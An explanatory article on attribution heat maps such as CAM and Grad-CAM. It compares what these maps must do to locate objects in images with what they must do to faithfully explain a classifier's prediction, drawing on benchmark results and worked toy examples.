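# Attribution maps for finding objects and for explaining predictions: what each use requires

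## Two questions asked of the same heat map

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is a heat map that scores each region of an image for its contribution to a classifier's output for one class. People use these maps to find objects, for example to mark every boat in a large photo collection without paying anyone to draw boxes by hand. They also use them to explain predictions, for example to learn whether a classifier's answer "boat" came from the boat or from something else in the picture. The same methods serve both purposes and the maps look alike, but a map that is good for one purpose may not be good for the other.

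### Class scores and feature maps

An image classifier uses the pixel values of an image to compute a number, called the class score, for each class. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A class's probability can therefore rise only because the scores of other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this as the reason for working with scores instead of probabilities.

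Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the output of the layer below. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found that filters in the second layer of their network responded to corners and edges, while filters in the fourth and fifth layers responded to dog faces, birds' legs and keyboards. One fifth-layer feature map responded to the grass behind the objects. This is unsurprising, because these networks learn from images that carry one label each, and the label "train" doesn't indicate which pixels show the train. Anything that reliably appears with trains can therefore raise the score for that label.

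### Three ways to compute a map

Gradient methods measure how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues computed the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass through the network, and used its absolute value as the pixel's value in the map. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would alter the class score a lot. Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards through the layers, but it divides the score among the pixels in shares that add up to the score.

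Perturbation methods change the image and record how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball in view, the network predicted "tennis ball". The method is slow because the network has to run again for every position of the square.

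Class activation mapping, or CAM, starts from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced it for networks with one particular ending. The network averages each of the last feature maps to a single number, multiplies each average by a weight for the class, and adds the products to get the class score. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at grid position $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ for the weight of that feature map for class $c$. The class activation map is then

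$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c \, f_k(x,y).$$

$M_c$ splits the sum that the network uses to compute the class score into one value per position. Adding these values gives the class score up to a constant factor. The factor appears because the network averages over positions instead of adding.

Suppose the last layer has two feature maps, each on a two-by-two grid. One responds to rails and has the value 3 in both bottom cells and 0 in the top cells. The other responds to carriage windows and has the value 2 in both top cells and 0 in the bottom cells. If the weights for "train" are 2 for the rails and 1 for the windows, the heat map has the value 2 in each top cell and 6 in each bottom cell. The total is 16, and 12 of that comes from the rails.

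Real grids are only a little larger than this. Zhou and colleagues used grids of 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 cells. In an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14 by 14 grid corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Software stretches the grid to the size of the image, but the resulting smooth blobs contain no more detail than the grid's 196 numbers.

Two later methods work on the same kind of grid but differ in how they weight the feature maps. Grad-CAM, introduced in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), takes its weights from gradients, so it does not need the special final layers that CAM requires. In one of the paper's segmentation examples, the map failed to highlight some very thin bicycles, and the paper suggests the coarse grid as the reason. HiResCAM, introduced in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and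 Carin, 2020), weights each grid position separately. All three methods give the same map on networks built for CAM, but they can disagree on other networks.

### Where is the object, and what did the output depend on?

An object's location is determined by the scene. A person can draw a box around a boat without knowing anything about the classifier, and the box stays correct if the classifier is replaced. But the parts of the image that affect the output depend on the model too, so they can change when the model changes, even if the image stays the same.

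*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that works from statistics of local image patches, and the other was a neural network. Both did well on boats, with average precision of 71% and 77% respectively. In almost all the boat images, layer-wise relevance propagation placed the evidence for the Fisher vector classifier mostly in the water at the bottom of the picture. For the neural network, it placed the evidence on the outline of the boat. When the researchers tried a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the neural network's map still showed positive evidence along the outline of the wreck. The Fisher vector classifier's map showed strong evidence against "boat", and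 the classifier labelled the photograph "aeroplane". The correct explanation therefore differs between the two classifiers, even though the correct box around a boat is the same for both.

Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, add that the winning method in the PASCAL competition recognised trains by their rails. They consider a map that highlights rails or water useful because it exposes a model that passes its test but will fail to recognise a boat on a trailer.

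Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, found the same pairs, trains with tracks and boats with water, while working on weakly supervised localisation, which means drawing boxes around objects using a model trained only on image labels. For that task, a map that covers the tracks is a mistake. They clustered the highlighted regions of each class by appearance, had a person mark each cluster as object or distractor, and deleted the distractors from the map. The share of speedboats localised correctly rose from 42% to 80%. They did not retrain the network, so it still computed its class scores from the distractors as well as the boats. The corrected map is therefore much better for finding speedboats but worse for explaining the prediction, because it leaves out part of what produced the score.

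In a simplified example, a photograph shows a train on its tracks. The map highlights either the train or the tracks, and the output depended on one or the other.

| The map falls on | The output depended on | For finding the train | For explaining the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| the train | the train | correct | correct |
| the train | the tracks | correct | error |
| the tracks | the train | error | error |
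| the tracks | the tracks | error | correct |

The two users disagree only when the output depended on the tracks. If it depended on the train, a map that finds the train is also a correct explanation, and one test could serve both users. But someone who wants an explanation does not yet know what the output depended on, and cannot find out by checking that the map covers the train.

Real cases are less clear-cut than those in the table. Many classifiers use both an object and its surroundings, and a map spreads its values over both. A map can also highlight the sky when the output depended on the tracks, so that it neither locates the train nor explains the prediction. If the output depended on the last carriage, a map that highlights the locomotive falls on the train but still gives the wrong explanation.

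### How the two uses grew up together

Samek and Müller separate the question an explanation method answers from the purpose for which somebody wants the answer, but the early papers mostly did not. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of images with a grey square to test whether the model was identifying the object's location or "just using the surrounding context". In their three example images, the probability of the correct class fell when the square covered the object, and they concluded that the model was localising objects. They had measured which parts of the image the prediction depended on, and in those examples these parts happened to coincide with the object's location.

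Simonyan and colleagues made the same step from influence to location in one sentence. They had defined their gradient map as a ranking of pixels by influence on the class score, and they wrote that one can expect the top pixels to "correspond to the object location in the image". They then used the map to segment objects for the 2013 localisation challenge on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. They built a colour model of the object from the top 5% of pixels and one of the background from the bottom 30%, and a standard algorithm called GraphCut used these models to separate the object from the background. They used colour because the map might catch only the most discriminative part of an object. Their error was 46.4% with five guesses per image. The winning entry, which was trained on more than image labels, had an error of 29.9%, but their own fully supervised entry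 from the year before had an error of 50.0%, so this was a good result for a method trained without bounding boxes. The pixels added by colour matching may well belong to the object, but the procedure does not show that the class score depended on them.

Zhou and colleagues presented CAM as a localisation technique and tuned their networks for it by removing layers so that the last grid would have more cells. This made GoogLeNet somewhat worse at classification but better at localisation. On the 2014 challenge, the altered network had a 37.1% error with five guesses, compared with 34.2% for the older AlexNet and 26.7% for the original GoogLeNet, both fully supervised. The same paper also describes the map as showing the regions that the network uses to identify a class. This description has a real basis for CAM, because the map's values add up to the class score.

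Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM both for finding objects and for explaining predictions. They treated finding the object as part of explaining, because they wanted a good visual explanation to show fine detail and to be class-discriminative, meaning that it localises the target category in the image. To test localisation, they drew boxes around the strongest region of each map on ImageNet images. To test faithfulness, or agreement with what the model's output depended on, they used rank correlation to compare each map with a Zeiler and Fergus-style occlusion map on 2,510 PASCAL images. A correlation of 1 would mean that both maps rank the regions identically, and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. They ran both tests on three of the methods, including c-MWP, which traces the winning activations back through the network.

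| Method | Localisation error, one guess | Localisation error, five guesses | Correlation with occlusion maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 0.254 |
| CAM | 57.20% | 45.14% | 0.208 |
| c-MWP | 70.92% | 63.04% | 0.220 |

Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all existing methods. Its correlation of 0.254 with the occlusion maps is weak support for calling any map faithful, even if the existing methods they tested scored lower. (Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant, reached 0.261.) The order of the methods is more interesting because it differs between the paper's two tests. c-MWP is far worse than CAM at finding objects but slightly better at matching the occlusion maps. The gap in correlation is small and the two tests used different images, so this difference doesn't support a strong conclusion.

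Grad-CAM and c-MWP were also compared on the pointing game, which counts a hit when the map's highest point lies on the object. In this version, a map could also score by correctly rejecting a class absent from the image. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%.

The Grad-CAM paper compared versions of the method by their localisation error. Grad-CAM discards negative values, which mark regions that count against the class, and without that step the error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a sound reason to discard them when finding objects but a poor one when explaining a prediction, since the score depended partly on evidence against the class. Samek and Müller list negative evidence among the things developers need to see how a model malfunctions.

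Selvaraju and colleagues also claimed that more faithful explanations are typically harder to interpret, because a fully faithful one would describe the entire model, which nobody could take in. They did not measure this trade-off, and in their own results Grad-CAM comes out ahead on both interpretability and faithfulness. Their argument also concerns how complete an explanation is, and a simple heat map that leaves out almost everything about the model can still be accurate in what it shows. Moreover, their evidence for interpretability came from localisation, pointing and segmentation as well as studies of human viewers, so part of the supposed trade-off is between finding objects and describing the model.

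Two demonstrations in the same paper judge Grad-CAM maps by different standards. In one, the researchers altered a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly, so that the network answered "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still fell on the dog and the cat, which the researchers counted as robustness. The maps are robust for finding the animals, but neither explains why the network answered "airliner". In the other demonstration, the researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on images from a search engine, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The maps fell on faces and hairstyles and missed the white coat and the stethoscope. The researchers treated this as information about the model, not as a localisation failure. After they added male nurses and female doctors to the training images, accuracy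 on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

In 2020, Draelos and Carin cited thirteen papers on weakly supervised localisation that build on CAM or Grad-CAM, and a group of medical imaging papers that use the same maps to explain models. They also reported that Grad-CAM sometimes highlights places the model did not use. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) use the term "localization interpretability" for explanations that pick out image regions. They caution that maps computed after training may not reflect the model's reasoning.

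## What finding an object requires of a map

To locate an object with a heat map, a researcher must first turn the map into a region. The researcher usually rescales each map's values to run from 0 to 1, chooses a threshold, and keeps every pixel at or above it. These pixels form a mask. If the task requires boxes, software draws the tightest box around each connected patch of the mask. The researcher then compares the mask or boxes with a reference region, a box or pixel mask that people have drawn around the object.

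Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, define the task formally for one class at a time. Let $s_{ij}$ be the map's value at pixel $(i,j)$, and let $T_{ij}$ be 1 if the pixel belongs to the object and 0 otherwise. The aim is to find a map and a threshold $\tau$ such that $s_{ij} \ge \tau$ exactly when $T_{ij} = 1$. They assume that each image contains objects of a single class, and they always use the map for the correct class, even if the classifier would have predicted another. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2021) point out in *Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Detection* that detection is harder, because a detector has to find every object in the scene.

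### From the task to the requirements

A threshold reproduces the reference mask exactly when

$$\min_{T_{ij}=1} s_{ij} \;\ge\; \tau \;>\; \max_{T_{ij}=0} s_{ij}.$$

The map must cover the whole object, so even the weakest object pixel has to reach the threshold. It must also leave out the background. Maps from classifiers tend to meet neither requirement. A network can often recognise a bird from its head, so the map may be high on the head and low on the wings and tail. It may also be high on the background, such as the rails under a train or the water around a boat. Choe and colleagues prove that for some data no threshold on the class evidence can label every pixel correctly.

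The map also has to respond to the right class. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "cat" is useless for finding the cat if it marks both animals.

Finally, the user has to be able to choose the threshold without knowing where the object is, because someone who already knew would not need the map. A method that works with a threshold of 0.1 in one photograph and only with 0.6 in the next is therefore hard to use, even if those thresholds would reproduce both reference masks perfectly.

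None of these requirements refers to the classifier's reasons for its answer. This is why any processing that brings the mask closer to the object is legitimate. *TriLite* (2026) describes a localisation method with unusually sharp maps, and gives an example of such processing. When branches hide part of a bird, the map breaks into fragments and the boxes around them come out too small. Drawing one box around all the fragments raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. The larger box takes in the branches, which had received little or no activation. That is a fault in an explanation, but a person drawing a box around the bird would include the branches too. (The researchers kept this step out of their main results so that the comparison with earlier methods would be fair.)

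Blurring a map is also acceptable when the goal is to find an object, such as a boat. Gradient maps are noisy, so Choe and colleagues smoothed them heavily before scoring how well they located objects. Blurring fills the gaps between high-valued pixels by mixing each pixel's value with those of its neighbours.

### Five ways to score a map

The simplest score is the pointing game, which is the share of images in which the map's highest point lies in the reference region. Mass share is the fraction of the map's total positive score that lies in the reference region. Researchers also call it "relevance mass accuracy" and "energy-based pointing game". Neither score needs a threshold.

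Intersection over union, or IoU, does need one. It compares two regions by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together, so identical regions score 1 and regions that don't overlap score 0.

Suppose an image is a single row of ten cells, with an object in cells 3 to 8.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
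| Map value | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The highest value is in cell 4, which is on the object, so the pointing game scores a hit. The values add up to 2.4, of which 2.3 lies on the object, so the mass share is 96%. The map is close to perfect by these two scores, but its IoU depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Cells kept | Cells shared with the object | Cells covered together | IoU |
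|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 and 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 3 to 6 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 2 to 8 | 6 | 7 | 0.86 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the map misses two thirds of the object. At 0.2, which Zhou and colleagues used for CAM, it still misses a third. A map with the value 1 in cell 4 and 0 everywhere else would score a hit in the pointing game and a mass share of 100%, but its IoU would be 0.17 at any threshold above zero. The pointing game and mass share penalise a map for highlighting the background, but not for leaving out most of the object.

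The same gap appears in real photographs. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, report that the peak of a classifier's CAM map fell inside the human box in 98% of the CUB test images. But the boxes they drew from CAM maps on CUB had an average IoU of only 0.57 with the human boxes.

Choe and colleagues use two measures that don't depend on a threshold fixed in advance. If the reference regions are pixel masks, they use pixel average precision. Precision at a threshold is the fraction of kept pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the fraction of the object's pixels that the mask keeps. They lower the threshold step by step, and at each step they multiply the precision by the increase in recall:

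$$\mathrm{PxAP} = \sum_l \mathrm{Prec}(\tau_l)\,\bigl(\mathrm{Rec}(\tau_l) - \mathrm{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\bigr).$$

In the row of ten cells, every kept cell is on the object at thresholds of 0.2 and above, and recall is 4/6 at 0.2. At 0.1, recall reaches 1, but precision drops to 6/7 because cell 2 is also kept. Pixel average precision is therefore 4/6 × 1 + 2/6 × 6/7, or about 0.95. The score is high because the map's only ranking error is a tie between cell 2 and part of the object. In the benchmark, Choe and colleagues pool the pixels of all images of a class before computing the score, so the score also falls if object pixels in one image have lower values than background pixels in another. They then average the scores over the classes and call the result mPxAP.

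Many datasets have boxes but no masks, and for these Choe and colleagues use MaxBoxAccV2. At a given threshold $\tau$, they count the share of images in which the best of the map's boxes reaches an IoU of at least $\delta$ with the reference box. For each $\delta$ of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, they find the $\tau$ that makes this share largest over the whole test set, then average the three shares. If the ten-cell row were the whole test set, the box at $\tau$ = 0.1 would pass for all three values of $\delta$, while the box at $\tau$ = 0.5 would pass only for $\delta$ = 0.3. The first version, MaxBoxAcc, appeared in the conference paper *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020). It used only $\delta$ = 0.5 and only the box around the largest connected patch, on the assumption that the object is usually large. *Learning from Synthetic Data via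 Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) still reports MaxBoxAccV2 for CUB, computed with Choe and colleagues' code.

Both measures describe how well a map could do with a well-chosen threshold, which makes them fair for comparing maps. But MaxBoxAccV2 finds the best threshold using the test set's boxes, so it does not show whether a user without boxes could find that threshold.

### A fair comparison, and what it did to five years of progress

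By 2020, papers had reported large gains over CAM in top-1 localisation, the usual score, which counts an image as correct only if the classifier predicts the right class and the box is accurate enough. The best score had risen from CAM's 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. Choe and colleagues suspected that much of this improvement did not come from better maps. Different papers used different thresholds. Some had chosen their settings by checking results on the test set, so they had used box labels in a task meant to be done without them. A method could also raise its top-1 score by classifying better, even if its boxes stayed the same.

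They therefore gave every method the same images and annotations. They divided each of three datasets into a large training set with image labels only, a small set with boxes or masks for choosing settings, and a test set for the final score. The number of images per class in the small set was 10 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about 5 for CUB's 200, and 25 for 100 classes from OpenImages, which has pixel masks. They trained each method on three networks (VGG, Inception and ResNet), tried 30 random settings for each combination of method, network and dataset, and kept the one that scored best on the small set. The search took about 9,000 GPU hours.

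They also added two baselines. One was a round blob in the centre of every image, which uses no learning and no information from the image. The other was a network trained directly on the small labelled set to separate foreground from background. They reasoned that a researcher who has these labels for choosing settings could just as well train on them.

| | ImageNet (MaxBoxAccV2) | CUB (mPxAP) | OpenImages (mPxAP) | Overall mean |
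|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred blob | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| Network trained on the small labelled set | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |

None of the five later methods tested on all three datasets had a higher overall mean score than CAM. The closest, CutMix, was 0.5 points below it, and the furthest, ACoL, 3.7 points below. The overall mean combines two different measures, so it is only a rough summary, but the results for each dataset support the same conclusion. The largest average gain over CAM on any dataset was 0.2 points, by Hide-and-Seek on ImageNet.

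Hide-and-Seek and ACoL both hide parts of the image or the feature maps during training so that the network has to use more of the object. Their maps spread further over the object, but in the examples Choe and colleagues show, the IoU at the best threshold hardly changed. The ten-cell row shows how this can happen. If the three values of 0.1 rose to 0.2, the IoU at a fixed threshold of 0.2 would increase from 0.67 to 0.86. But the original map already reached 0.86 at a threshold of 0.1, so the new map is no better at separating the object from the background. The two methods improved classification by 2.8 and 2.3 points on average, which would have raised their top-1 localisation scores even if their boxes were no better.

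The centred blob scores 50.5 because people tend to put their subject in the middle of a photograph. On the ten-cell row, where the object is exactly in the middle, a blob that peaks in cells 5 and 6 and falls off evenly on both sides has an IoU of 1 at the right threshold. A localisation score of 50 therefore means little without the blob's score on the same images. On CUB, methods with randomly chosen settings often did worse than the blob.

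The advantage of the network trained on labels varies more than the overall mean suggests, from 14 points on CUB to 6 on OpenImages and only 3 on ImageNet. CUB favours this network because every image shows a bird, so five labelled images for each of 200 species provide 1,000 examples of how to outline one. The network is not told which class to look for, but it can still score higher because each image contains only one kind of object. These benchmarks therefore hardly test whether a map responds to the right class.

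Choe and colleagues also scored several explanation methods as object finders on OpenImages, using the same trained networks as for CAM. Plain gradients are the sensitivity maps that Simonyan and colleagues introduced. Integrated gradients average the gradient over a series of images running from solid black to the photograph. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

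| Method | VGG | Inception | ResNet | Mean mPxAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 59.2 | 63.6 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 58.6 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 57.5 |
| Plain gradients | 55.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 | 54.8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.2 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| Centred blob | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |

CAM did best on all three networks, although it beat integrated gradients on VGG by only 0.6 points. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored about 45 on average, below the blob. These figures are a good reason to choose CAM over gradients for finding objects.

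### Choosing settings without boxes

Murtaza and colleagues object that Choe and colleagues' protocol still depends on boxes that a real user would not have. With ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, someone must annotate 10,000 images by hand. Choosing the model by its classification accuracy instead, and letting an automatic rule set the threshold from the map's own values, works badly. Localisation on CUB is best early in training and then gets worse while classification is still improving, so the best classifier is a poor choice for finding objects.

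Their solution is to generate rough boxes by machine for the validation images and to use these to choose both the model and the threshold. They tried three sources of boxes:

- Selective Search merges neighbouring patches of similar pixels into candidate objects and needs no training.
- CLIP, a network trained on millions of pairs of images and texts, produces a CAM-style map for the class name, and the largest region of that map gives the box.
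- A region proposal network suggests boxes around anything that looks like an object. It has learned to do so from human boxes in other datasets.

Selective Search and the region proposal network suggest many boxes per image. Murtaza and colleagues kept those that contained the peak of a trained classifier's CAM, and if several remained, they took the one with the strongest classifier response. The weakness of the pointing game doesn't matter here, because the peak only has to pick out a box, and the box supplies the object's extent.

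The table gives the share of test images in which CAM's box reached an IoU of at least 0.5, depending on which boxes were used to choose the model and threshold.

| Boxes used for choosing settings | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 69.20% | 63.88% |
| Region proposal network | 68.93% | 62.89% |
| CLIP | 67.98% | 63.88% |
| Selective Search | 22.79% | 45.91% |
| None | 29.37% | 46.83% |

CLIP's boxes are nearly as good as human ones for this purpose, and they require no box labels at any stage. The region proposal network does about as well, but its training required boxes drawn by people. Using Selective Search's boxes is slightly worse than using none. They were still adequate for choosing the model. CAM scored 61.20% on CUB and 63.60% on ImageNet when Selective Search's boxes were used to choose the model and the test set's human boxes were used to set the threshold. This is probably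 because choosing a model only requires ranking the candidates, which can be done correctly with rough boxes, whereas setting the threshold with boxes of the wrong size produces regions of the wrong size.

The 2024 results also update Choe and colleagues' verdict. SAT, a 2023 method that uses a transformer instead of a convolutional network, scored 89.93% on CUB and 69.05% on ImageNet when CLIP's boxes guided the settings. Those scores are 22 and 5 points above CAM's under the same protocol. Some of the gain may come from the different network rather than from the way SAT makes its maps, but the field has clearly progressed since 2020.

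### Finding objects in 2025 and 2026

People without box labels of their own can now start from a model that takes the name of the object as input. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) traces the rapid development since 2023 of open-vocabulary detectors. These draw boxes for any category a user types in. Grounding DINO combines a detector with training on language, and YOLO-World gives up some accuracy for speed. A user who wants masks can pass the boxes to Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines the object in each box. A user can also ask a vision-language model in plain words for the coordinates of a box, as *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does to test such models.

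Given a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) returns a mask for every matching object in one step. On LVIS, a benchmark with a large vocabulary of objects, it reached a mask average precision of 48.8 without training on that benchmark, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system. Its training data included 52 million high-quality masks, so mask labels are still necessary, but Meta has paid for them and users don't have to.

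SAM 3's design also avoids a problem built into CAM. One component estimates whether the concept is present anywhere in the image, and others locate it, assuming it is present. The model multiplies the two scores. Carion and colleagues separated these steps because recognition benefits from whole-image context, while localisation depends on local information. CAM uses the same numbers for both, so if water helps the network recognise a boat, the water appears in the map. SAM 3 can use the water to detect that a boat is present and still leave the water out of the mask.

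SAM 3 fails mostly at recognising what the user has named. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *TAG* that it outlined a cushion almost perfectly, with an IoU of 0.93, but labelled it "pillow". On ADE20K, a benchmark of varied scenes, correcting the names while leaving the masks unchanged raised the mean IoU by 47.2 points. Those corrections came from the reference labels, so they show how much wrong names lower the score, but a user could not apply them. Zhu and colleagues also trained a small add-on with image labels alone, the same kind that a CAM classifier learns from. It raised mean IoU from 37.5 to 52.7 on ADE20K, from 66.9 to 80.3 on street scenes and from 27.6 to 61.4 on aerial photographs. Image labels are therefore still valuable for finding objects, even without a heat map.

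Specialist images are harder for SAM 3. *MedSAM3* (2025) reports that SAM 3 almost completely failed on two medical datasets, one of cell nuclei and one of retinal blood vessels, and that it relied heavily on spatial hints on medical images. In *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026), SAM 3 returned nothing for 35% of the phrases naming a concrete object in a painting and 46% of those naming an iconographic figure or subject. Where it did find something, thresholded heat maps from a multimodal language model were much coarser than its masks, and their average IoU with those masks was 0.23 for concrete objects. The comparison used SAM 3's masks as the reference, so it cannot show which was closer to the painted object, and it did not include a classifier's CAM maps. The literature seems to lack a direct test of CAM against SAM 3 on human-drawn boxes.

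Without such a test, a classifier's heat map is worth trying when a promptable model does not recognise the concept, image labels exist but nobody can draw even a few boxes, and a rough location is enough. A lesion type or manufacturing defect known only by a catalogue number might meet these conditions. If someone can mark the object's location in a few images per class, Choe and colleagues' results support training directly on those annotations.

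A heat map can also help produce a more precise outline of the object. *Region-CAM* (2025) describes how researchers threshold class activation maps to get seeds, rough regions used to train a segmentation model. A simpler option would be to give the map's highest point to a SAM model as a click and let it draw the outline. The pointing scores suggest this could work on ordinary photographs, since the peak fell inside the human-drawn box in 98% of CUB test images and 89% of ImageNet ones. On specialist images, the user would first have to check both the peaks and the outlines against a few hand-drawn examples.

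## What explaining a prediction requires of a map

Someone who uses a heat map to find a bird can check the map against an outline of the bird. There is no such outline for an explanation, so researchers have to define what counts as a correct explanation before they can test whether a map gives one.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They were writing about language models, but the distinction applies to images too. A map for "train" that covers the train is plausible, but it is faithful only if the model's score depended on the train.

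They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may act on reasons that the model never used.

Nobody can test faithfulness by looking at maps and deciding whether they make sense. A person who understood the model well enough to do that wouldn't need the maps. Hand-drawn answers don't help either, because they record what people think the model should have used. (Experiments in which researchers plant the evidence themselves are an exception, since the researchers then know what the model had to use.)

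Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, so their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

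Since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, researchers test measurable substitutes. According to the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, these substitutes rest on different assumptions, and how to validate faithfulness is still an open problem. For attribution maps, the usual substitute is agreement between the map and what the output depended on. But "depended on" has several meanings, which can lead to different answers for the same image.

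### Two identical dogs

Suppose a photograph shows two identical dogs, one on the left and one on the right. A model runs a detector on each half, which outputs 1 if the dog is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The score for "dog" is the larger of the two outputs, which is 1. There are at least three reasonable ways to measure how much the score depended on each dog.

- One is the effect of removal. If a grey square hides the left dog, the score stays at 1 because the right dog is still visible. The same is true the other way round, so each dog has an effect of 0, although hiding both reduces the score to 0.
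- Another is sufficiency. With everything hidden except the left dog, the score is still 1. Either dog alone is enough.
- A region can also have a share of the score. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the score into shares by revealing the regions one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each region adds. Whichever dog appears first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each dog gets 0.5.

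In *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, Lim, Lee and Kim (2021) use an image with two dogs to distinguish two kinds of region. The smallest evidential region is the least area that preserves the prediction by itself, and it needs only one dog. The smallest susceptive region is the least area whose alteration changes the prediction, and it has to involve both dogs. Their method favours small maps and, without a further constraint, would tend to find the evidential region, so they added a penalty that applies when the rest of the image still supports the class.

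If an image contains two dogs and one of them was sufficient for the prediction, a map that marks only that dog correctly shows what was sufficient. A map used to find the dogs has to mark both.

The three measures disagree because this model treats the dogs as interchangeable. Two other models also give this photograph a score of 1. One averages the two detections, and the other takes the smaller, so it needs both dogs.

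| How the model computes the score | Drop when one dog is hidden | Score with one dog alone | Shapley value of each dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger detection | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average detection | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smaller detection | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same for all three models. They divide the score correctly in each case, but a user can't tell from them how the score would change if one dog were removed from the picture.

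All three measures agree only for the model that takes the average. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, heat maps are based on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. A network that can recognise a bird from either its head or its wings breaks this assumption in the same way as the model that takes the larger detection.

The measures can differ even when the dogs aren't identical. If the right dog's detection is 0.9, hiding the left dog lowers the score by 0.1 and hiding the right dog changes nothing. The Shapley values are 0.55 and 0.45. A gradient map would be zero on the right dog, because a small change to the lower detection doesn't alter the maximum. The dogs are just as visible as before, so someone looking for them would still want both marked.

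### What a faithful map has to do

Whichever measure the user chooses, an explanation has to meet some conditions that don't apply to finding objects.

The map has to change when the features the model depends on change, so the boat classifier that used the water and the one that used the boat's outline should get different maps. Researchers check a weak version of this requirement with randomisation tests, which replace the learned weights with random ones to see whether the map changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a converse assumption, made in many studies, that models with the same predictions must have the same reasoning and so should get the same explanation. This is doubtful if the predictions agree only on a test set. For example, the two boat classifiers could agree on every boat at sea and still disagree about a wreck on land.

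The map also has to mark evidence outside the object if the model used it. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) object to scoring explanations against bounding boxes because this would penalize a map for marking the road under a car, even if the classifier had used it.

A map that explains a prediction should give a value of zero to regions that cannot affect the output. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) states that a heat map indicates to its users that the network used the highlighted areas. Suppose software cuts off the bottom strip of each photograph before the network receives it. Any positive value on that strip is an error in an explanation, even if the strip contains a boat that a person searching for boats would want marked.

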